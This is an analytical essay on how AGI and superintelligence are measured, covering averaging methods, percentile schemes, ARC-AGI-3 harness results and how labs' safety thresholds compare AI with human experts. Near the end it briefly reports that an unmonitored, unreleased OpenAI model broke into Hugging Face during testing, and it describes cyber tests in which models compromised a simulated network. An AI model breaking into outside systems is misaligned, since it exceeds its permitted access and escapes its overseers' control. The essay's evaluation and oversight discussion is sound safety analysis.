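Psychologists identified the ten abilities by studying which test scores rise and fall together among people. Using the same list for machines assumes at least configural invariance, meaning that each task depends on the same ability in a machine as in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe cases in which it doesn't. Many developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very large context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. If yesterday's conversation is still in the window, the model can summarise a story from it without using long-term memory. A person who can summarise yesterday's story can probably also remember what happened last month, but the model can't once the window is full. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion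 of generality.

The equal weights raise a separate problem. Within the ten abilities, planning a trip under several constraints and drawing circles quickly with a mouse are each worth one point. Theory of mind, the understanding of what other people know and believe, is worth two. These values don't follow from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

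The choice of weights would hardly matter for comparing people. If ten abilities all correlate at 0.5, which is typical of human tests, a total that counts any five of them double correlates at 0.995 with the equally weighted total, so the two rank people in nearly the same order. GPT-5's abilities are so uneven that its total is 66 per cent if its five best count double and 48 per cent if its five worst do.

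Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single total score can mislead, because a system could score 90 per cent and still be severely impaired by having no long-term memory. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

As long as every weight is positive, the choice of weights does not affect whether a system scores 100 per cent. No ability can earn more than its ten points, however superhuman it is, so proving research theorems cannot make up for a poor memory. To count as AGI, a system therefore needs full marks on every ability on a long list. The weights affect only the estimates of how far a system is from AGI.

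### Averages that punish weakness

Other ways of averaging penalize serious weaknesses more than the arithmetic mean does. Suppose an AI scores 95, 90 and 20 on three abilities and a person scores 60 on each. The AI has the higher arithmetic mean, 68.3 to 60. But its geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 55.5, which is lower than the person's 60.

Even with the arithmetic mean, the AI's lead depends on the weights. If the third ability has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, the AI is ahead when

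$$92.5\,(1-w) + 20w > 60$$

which is true as long as *w* is below about 0.45. Someone who regards the third ability as nearly half of intelligence should rank the person higher.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets great strength in one area make up for total failure in another. Fourati compares a mind to an engineered system, whose weakest part can limit the whole, and proposes a family of averages called generalised means:

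$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s_i$ are the scores on *n* abilities, and the exponent *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches −∞ it approaches the lowest score. For the AI above, these four values are 68.3, 55.5, 41.9 and 20. The AI ranks above the person when *p* is greater than about 0.32 and below the person when *p* is less than that.

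Fourati avoids picking one exponent by averaging the results over all values from −1 to 1. The AI in the example then scores about 55 and the person 60. Using the ten scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24 per cent. (Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58 per cent, a point above the total in the table.) The range is also a choice, which Fourati defends by arguing that exponents below −1 reduce almost everything to the weakest score, while those above 1 hide failures.

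Much of the drop from 58 to 24 comes from GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with a hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's overall score from 24 per cent to about 36, though no memory test could distinguish a millionth from a hundredth. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that is identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30 per cent for storing memories. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its score on Fourati's measure would rise to about 55 per cent. Most of that rise comes from no longer having a zero, though it may well be right to reward a model so heavily for first being able to store memories.

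The geometric mean also requires each test to have a true zero. Suppose the examiners add some trivially easy questions to the third test, so that everyone gains 20 points. The AI now has 95, 90 and 40, and the person 60, 60 and 80. The AI's geometric mean rises to 69.9 and the person's only to 66.0, so the AI overtakes the person although neither's abilities have changed. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score can't change who has the higher arithmetic mean. However, doubling everyone's marks on one test can, while leaving the order of the geometric means the same. Scores on ability tests seldom have either a natural zero or a natural unit.

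Fourati offers some outside evidence for the new measure. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and these results are closer to the new measure's 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an ideal mind have no common unit, so their similarity is weak confirmation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent on the same puzzles in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, but that does not show that it is 96 per cent of the way to AGI.

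Fourati disagrees with Hendrycks's group about how far GPT-5 was from AGI. They agree on what AGI is, because any generalised mean of a system's ability scores is 100 only if every score is 100.

### Percentiles without a total

In 2023, Google DeepMind moved away from a single total score when its researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a system's performance and generality separately. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "Superhuman" if it does better than everyone. Requiring only "most" tasks allows for uneven abilities, but it also lets a system qualify even if it fails completely at some of them.

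Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a stricter scheme. Ryan Burnell had led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models' scores, and one of his co-authors is Shane Legg, who helped devise universal intelligence. They list ten faculties:

- perception, attention, memory, learning and reasoning
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
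- metacognition, and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others

Researchers would test a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on every faculty, giving them the same instructions and tools as the system. They would then report the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

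A percentile doesn't require a unit. Stretching the scale of a memory test in any way that keeps the scores in order doesn't change the share of people a system outperforms. Percentiles therefore avoid the problem with averages, but they don't show how far ahead a system is once it has passed everybody.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on one or more of their ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone on each, but even then Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

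These standards are harder to meet than they sound, because people's abilities are uneven too. If scores on the ten faculties follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 is at or above the 99th percentile on all ten. Refusing to call a machine "human-level" because one faculty is at the 45th percentile would therefore hold it to a standard that most people don't meet.

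Combining scores is also a problem within each faculty. "Reasoning" includes deduction, induction and more, so someone has to turn the results of many tasks into one score before working out a percentile. A system that is excellent at deduction and poor at induction could get almost any percentile, depending on how the results are combined. Burnell and colleagues suggest item response theory as one solution, but a single item response model for people and machines needs items that work the same way for both.

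Their paper profiles three imaginary systems but no real ones, because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build the missing tests when they announced the scheme in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

### Superiority on nearly every task

Definitions of superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, mostly avoid averages by requiring a system to outperform humans in nearly every domain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, is stricter: in every cognitive domain, a superintelligence must either be significantly better than all humans or perform perfectly. The second option covers games such as noughts and crosses,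 which a careful person already plays perfectly.

This approach is attractive because dominance, which means being at least as good on every task and better on at least one, needs very little measurement. It requires knowing only who did better on each task, not whether a point in chess is worth a point in translation or whether a test has equal units. Dominance doesn't even require measurement invariance, since it compares results on the tasks themselves and not a latent variable behind them. For the same reason, it implies nothing about tasks that are not on the list.

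Even on a single task, it can be unclear who did better. A program that wins 55 games out of 100 against the world champion is better on average but loses often. Yudkowsky has a separate category, "weakly superhuman", for a machine that usually beats even the best humans and always beats most people.

Choosing the list of tasks is a greater difficulty. Adding a task can remove dominance but never create it, so a longer list makes the standard harder to meet. Dividing a task more finely has the same effect. A machine may be better than a translator at translation overall but worse at translating jokes from her home town. If tasks are divided finely enough, practically everyone is best at something, such as remembering their own childhood. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes such cases but doesn't specify whose interest counts.

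Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" also poses a problem, because deciding what counts as one task is a way of assigning weights. A machine that wins 19 tasks out of 20 has won 95 per cent of them. If someone splits the task it lost into five smaller ones and it loses all five, it has won 19 out of 24, or 79 per cent. Allowing exceptions also makes the size of the gaps matter. The AI that scored 95, 90 and 20 beats the person on two abilities out of three, but the gaps determine how much weight the third ability can have before the person comes out ahead. An ordinal scale doesn't show how large the gaps are, which is also a problem for Bostrom's "greatly". A definition that tolerates a few failures is more realistic, but a system that meets it may not be ahead under every reasonable rule.

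The group of humans that AI is compared with also varies, even among descriptions of one petition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". A signatory wrote in Asia Times that AI companies aim to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) describes a technology that could exceed the intelligence of "all of humanity".

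These are three different standards. A machine that outperforms everyone at 60 per cent of tasks could meet the press release's definition but not the signatory's. A machine that outperforms each individual person at every task may still do worse than people working together. Suppose it can check 1,000 pages of contracts an hour and the fastest lawyer can check 50. A hundred lawyers that fast would check 5,000 pages between them, but six copies of the machine would check 6,000, so comparing a machine with humanity also requires deciding how many copies count as one system. A law that banned "superintelligence" without specifying one of these standards would leave its main term ambiguous.

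### GPT-6 Astra on the proposed tests

The evidence on Astra comes mostly from separate tests of particular skills. The most discussed is ARC-AGI-3, the set of small unfamiliar environments on which Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a kind of dominance in learning rather than in finished skills. A single skill that people pick up more easily would refute the claim that a system meets this definition, but no number of successes can fully prove it. ARC Prize therefore looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and designs a new test when the old one is solved.

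ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at several levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes, while the other keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
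|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the same two changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the test with the standard harness. But the higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago and would be handicapped if they had to rely on written notes between moves. In another trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. The human participants had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

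The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who finished the level. With the harness that keeps its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96 per cent of levels. The median excludes people who gave up, which makes humans look better than they were and Astra's result more impressive. But because the baseline is a median, some people may have finished many of the levels in fewer actions than Astra.

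Efficiency also depends on whether it is measured in actions or money. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts. Astra learns these games in fewer actions than people do, but people may well learn them for less money.

Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November and 100 for GPT-6.2 a week later. The change of harness may account for some of that rise. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came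 from a harness, not the model*.

AGI Society checked Astra against a much longer list of tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It found that none of them was generally accepted, and nobody had tried Astra on several of them. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores look uneven, but without human scores on the same tests they don't show where Astra is below people, because AutomationBench may be harder for people too.

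Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed a rule that allows for uneven abilities. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on any eight would be strong evidence of generality. The rule is easy to apply, and a couple of odd failures don't disqualify a system. But it weights all ten tasks equally, so a system that fails the two most important ones still passes.

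### The argument that AGI arrived earlier

Some researchers think AGI arrived well before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already general, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. This definition requires a breadth of abilities but sets almost no minimum for how well a system must perform.

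A more demanding version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for their university, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superhuman ability. No individual person has the first two. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, says that people who demand them are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

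Chen and colleagues look for evidence of general intelligence in tiers, as we do with people. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation, at the level of a Turing test. In one such test in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The middle tier includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have reached the first two tiers and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

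The order of the tiers comes from what people find hard. The chatbots' chemistry results suggest that this may not be the right order for machines, so a system could pass the middle tier and still fail at something every eight-year-old can do. Such evidence is more convincing the more separate abilities it covers, and Chen and colleagues look at several.

Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as doing what humans can do, which includes some tasks that involve moving about, yet dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin repeated an old argument that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. We infer intelligence from a person's answers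 partly because we know that a human brain produced them, and Maudlin thinks using that knowledge is reasonable, not prejudiced.

In *AI and the human mind*, a related reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers know language models work by learning to predict text, and that this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. The argument seems to prove too much, since it would also imply that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained all human behaviour by the workings of neurons. Likewise, a full account of a chess program's code doesn't show that the program is bad at chess. Maudlin's point is harder to dismiss, but it is about what "intelligence" means and doesn't affect whether a machine outperforms people on a set of tasks.

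Chen and colleagues also disagree with ARC Prize about whether efficient learning matters. Critics complain that language models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is just as good as one who took a single year. On ARC Prize's definition, the slower learner has a weaker claim to general intelligence. Both views are reasonable, but a model that knows a vast amount and learns slowly would meet Chen and colleagues' definition and fail ARC Prize's.

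### Vague boundaries

Chen and colleagues admit that they have no exact test for general intelligence and that any precise threshold would be arbitrary. They argue that we can still recognise clear cases, such as that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has likewise replied to sceptics that a vague boundary does not make a concept incoherent. For example, no particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but we have no difficulty calling a man with no hair bald.

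The reply is a sound answer to worries about vagueness. People can talk sensibly about human-level AI without first deciding between the 50th and the 51st percentile, and the lack of a sharp line is a poor reason to dismiss the question.

But many disputes about AGI are not about borderline cases. The AI with scores of 95, 90 and 20 is more than eight points ahead of the person on one kind of average and more than four points behind on another. The two averages would still disagree if we measured more precisely or agreed to tolerate a blurred line. In such cases "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague, much as "the biggest country" is ambiguous because Russia is clearly the biggest by area and India by population. People who announce AGI can resolve the ambiguity by saying which measure they mean. They wouldn't need to for a machine that beats a given person at everything on an agreed list, just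 as we can say India is bigger than Malta without specifying a measure, because it is bigger by both area and population.

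## Human comparisons in safety thresholds and laws

A company's safety policy has to be more precise than an announcement of AGI, because staff need to know when to add safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a list of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their policies call for extra safeguards. The thresholds concern particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that speed up AI research, and none of the lists includes human-level general intelligence.

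The current versions are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

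### Tasks, help and equivalence

Most of the thresholds depend on whether a system can complete a task, help a person do something, or match a human worker or team. For each danger, OpenAI has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development.

| Kind | Policy and area | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Task | OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, "given only a high level desired goal" |
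| Help | OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training |
| Help | Google DeepMind, cyber | Give attackers enough "uplift" to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Equivalence | OpenAI, AI research, High | Have the impact of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| Equivalence | Anthropic, AI research | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |
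| Equivalence | Google DeepMind, AI research | Automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI |

A threshold defined by a task doesn't require a scale of human ability. If the task is breaking into a well-protected network, a system can meet the threshold even if no one knows how many people could do the same.

Applying a help threshold requires people only as subjects in an experiment. Suppose researchers ask 200 beginners to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure and let a random half of them consult an AI system. If 30 of those with the system succeed and 10 of those without it do, the system has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Both groups consist of people, so a human test suits both, and the researchers don't have to score the system itself.

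How much a model appears to help depends on what the unaided group may use. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for new kinds of weapon, is a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline captures gains that accumulate across models. Suppose a company adds safeguards when a model raises beginners' success rate by 20 points, and each new model raises it by another 5. The fourth model crosses the threshold if the company measures from a fixed baseline, but no model ever crosses it if the company compares each one only with its predecessor.

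An equivalence threshold requires comparing people with machines, but the comparison can be of their work rather than their intelligence.

Some thresholds combine these kinds of comparison. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a system could help a well-funded team enough to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The kind of comparison can also determine whether a system meets a threshold. If criminals already had equally good tools, a system that completed the attacks could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber but not Google DeepMind's, because it would add little to what attackers could do.

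### Expert scores as a stand-in for help

Experiments with beginners are slow and expensive, so companies also test models alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety, describes four tests for the High threshold in biology and chemistry. OpenAI set three cut-offs at about the 80th percentile of experts who took the same test, and the fourth at a consensus score for experts.

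| Test | Experts | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 19 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | Not given | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 12 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

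The threshold concerns help to beginners, but the tests compare Astra with experts. A high score is good evidence of practical skill in biologists, because most of them learned to fix experiments by doing experiments. Astra learned mainly from data, so the same score could indicate less practical skill. The score could also understate how much Astra would help a beginner, since a model can answer questions for hours. Without evidence that the tests work the same way for Astra and biologists, the 80th percentile is a convention for deciding when to be careful.

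The cut-offs are also imprecise. The 80th percentile of 12 experts is roughly the third-best score. In a random sample of that size, the third-best expert could plausibly fall anywhere between the 52nd and 95th percentiles of all such experts.

The adjustment for refusals makes sense for safety but not for comparing abilities. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous requests, so its raw score can understate what it knows. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper limit, and on the tacit knowledge test that limit is above the cut-off while the raw score is below it. Using the higher figure is justified because needless safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. However, the 90 per cent figure does not prove that Astra knows more than the experts.

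For the Critical level, OpenAI uses tests without a human score. In one, the model predicts how mutations affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about the cut-offs for its three new tests and chose an R² of 0.60 for this one. Astra reached 0.40. The experts helped decide how accurate the predictions would have to be to cause concern, but the cut-off didn't depend on how well they could make such predictions themselves.

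### What it would take to equal a researcher

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder to judge for AI research than for biology because all three companies define an AI research threshold by equivalence to researchers. OpenAI's Critical level includes "a superhuman research-scientist agent", the closest any of these policies comes to "exceeds human intelligence". OpenAI's phrase does not specify which scientists the agent must outperform, at which parts of their work, or how many copies of it may work together.

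The most workable meaning of "equivalent" is replacement. A company could give some of a team's projects to the system and see whether it gets as much done as the researchers would have. The test measures output, so it doesn't require people and machines to share a latent variable. A mechanical digger, for example, can replace fifty labourers with shovels although it has few of their abilities.

Whether a system can replace researchers still depends on its cost and on how many researchers it must replace. Anthropic allows the system to cost up to five times as much as its researchers, while Google DeepMind requires roughly comparable costs. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year and the system could do their work for $4 billion, it would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic also requires the system to replace the entire research staff, while Google DeepMind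 requires it to be able to replace "any team", which presumably means every team but could be read as just one.

A jagged profile makes replacement much harder than a high average suggests. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If 80 per cent of the work goes ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, the project would go only 5 times as fast. OpenAI's other test for the Critical level is met if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. By this formula, AI would have to take over at least four fifths of the work to meet the test, however good it was at its share. The formula assumes that the steps follow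 one another and that people don't reorganise their work around the AI, so the share needed could be lower.

To reach OpenAI's High level, a model only has to increase researchers' output as much as giving each of them a mid-career assistant would. Nobody knows exactly how large that increase would be, because OpenAI never gave all its researchers such assistants in 2024, so the company uses proxies. In one, models had to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78 per cent, below OpenAI's cut-off for High. A score on this test is weaker evidence of wider research skill in a model than in a person.

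Companies have had to rely heavily on their own judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises that framework for depending on internal judgement with little external accountability.

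### Measuring progress or shares of the work

Another approach ignores researchers' abilities and measures how fast AI improves. Anthropic also counts its threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. It defines doubling as making two ordinary years of progress in one. In its example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

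This test compares AI with earlier AI, so it needs no human scale. Measuring progress in years also avoids much of Lewis's objection that capability has no natural unit. If a system reaches the two-year forecast after one year, rescaling the capability scores doesn't change that. But someone has to make the forecast, and the definition works only if people agree on how to extend the trend. If a score rises from 1 to 9 in the first year, multiplying by nine again gives 81, whereas adding eight again gives 17.

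Speeding up progress is also different from making researchers more productive. Twice as much research effort may produce less than twice the progress, for example if experiments must wait for computing power. Anthropic had to clarify this distinction in April 2026, after readers noticed that the wording could mean either.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. A share of work has a true zero, so we can say that Claude's share grew more than 26-fold without measuring its intelligence.

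The estimate does not show how many researchers Claude could replace. If people lead 740 projects and Claude leads another 260 that nobody would otherwise have had time for, Claude leads 26 per cent of the projects without having replaced anyone. The figure would also change if Anthropic counted hours or value instead of projects, or used a stricter meaning of "led". If Anthropic's models tend to overrate AI's part in the work, more ratings from them would not correct the error. The rise since February is more informative than the level, as long as the method stayed the same.

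### Cyber ability

Examiners can judge cyber ability more directly, by checking whether a system has completed a dangerous task. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Without needing an intelligence score or a human baseline, the institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

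The result may overstate what the models could do to a real company, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute could check this by correcting the error and adding defenders, but no change to the test would settle what "superhuman" means.

People can still disagree about which tasks count toward a task threshold. OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" (well-protected) targets. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded against hardened software in tests that the company's own experts supervised. Irregular, an outside security company, observed no successful attacks on *fully* hardened targets when it tested the model. Both findings can be true, but a regulator would need a list of targets or a definition of "hardened" to know whether a model had crossed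 the threshold.

Test material that a model saw in training can also inflate its results. Astra got full marks on one public benchmark of known security flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of those flaws were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after that data ended.

Human ability influences the choice of tasks. People regard a system as well protected largely because human attackers rarely get in. If some targets that defeat people are easy for machines, a list based on human experience will contain poor indicators of machine ability, but a successful attack on one of those targets still shows that the machine can breach it.

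### A composite index below its threshold

A single index of general ability can fail to reflect one dangerous ability. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any system that averages at least 70 on five abilities, and experts consider a cyber score of 80 dangerous. A system could reach that cyber score and still average below 70, so the rule would not cover it.

| | Writing | Mathematics | Planning | Science | Cyber | Average |
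|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 65 | 50 | 55 | 95 | 65 |
| System B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 78 |

System A is far above the danger level for cyber but five points below the composite threshold, so the regulator requires no safeguards. System B triggers the safeguards although it is poor at cyberattacks. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. With five equal weights, a system that scores 80 in cyber and zero on the other four averages 16. The threshold would have to be 16 or lower to catch every system that scores at least 80 in cyber, and almost every useful system would exceed that.

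Averages that give extra weight to low scores, like the one Fourati proposed for AGI, are even less suited to safety thresholds. System A's geometric mean is 63, two points lower than its ordinary average. A system that is bad at planning may be further from AGI, but it isn't necessarily less dangerous to a computer network. Separate thresholds avoid this problem because crossing any one of them triggers safeguards.

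A threshold based on a composite score could similarly have missed Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber. The Michael Dukakis Institute reports that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. A threshold of 63 would have caught Fable 5.1 but not Astra. The index was therefore a poor guide to Astra's rating, though Fable 5.1 may have been at least as dangerous. OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry but below High in AI self-improvement, and no single level could have conveyed all three results.

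### The case for a general index

A general index takes less work to apply than separate thresholds, because developers already publish many of the scores it needs. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested. Separate thresholds cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, and a good test for a new danger can take months to build.

The index predicts untested abilities better when abilities are more strongly correlated. Benchmark scores in Ilić and Gignac's study had an average correlation of 0.73. Suppose the index has the same correlation with some untested ability, and both follow a bell curve. A model two standard deviations above average on the index would then have about a 75 per cent chance of being more than one standard deviation above average on the untested ability, compared with 16 per cent for a model about which nothing is known.

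That is a good reason to run more tests but not to skip them. One in four such models would still fall below the mark, so a low score on the index does not rule out a high score on the ability. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks in roughly this way. When it changes a model, it decides whether the model needs a full assessment for dangerous abilities based partly on the model's general performance.

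OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It adopted this general trigger after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A general trigger can protect against abilities that OpenAI has not predicted, but someone must still decide whether a new model is "at least as capable" when it is better than Sol at some things and worse at others.

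Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a general measure for the whole industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he suggested perplexity as a shared metric for limits on development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

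Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of text before receiving it. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and gives a precise result if all developers use the same text, divide it into pieces in the same way and keep it out of their training data. But it may miss later improvements. Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but were worse at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could therefore let a developer increase a model's dangerous abilities through further training or better tools.

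A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a different kind of limit. They want AI companies to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits would be relative to people and could loosen as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

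This proposal has the most demanding measurement requirements in this field. A limit on *how much* smarter than people a system may be requires a common scale with meaningful distances. Perplexity isn't such a scale, since we can't tell from a perplexity of 3 how far a model is ahead of anyone at science or persuasion. Examiners could address the concern about control without a common scale by planting errors in a system's work and seeing how many its human supervisors find. If the supervisors often miss serious errors, they can't oversee the system adequately, regardless of how much more intelligent it is than they are.

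### Definitions that a regulator could apply

Laws need definitions that officials and companies can apply in the same way, preferably before a model is released. The main definitions differ in how much measurement they require.

| Definition | What an official would have to establish | Human scale needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in the 2026 US executive order | That the system is AI | No |
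| "Artificial superintelligence" in a 2025 Senate bill | That it matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, among other things | Yes |
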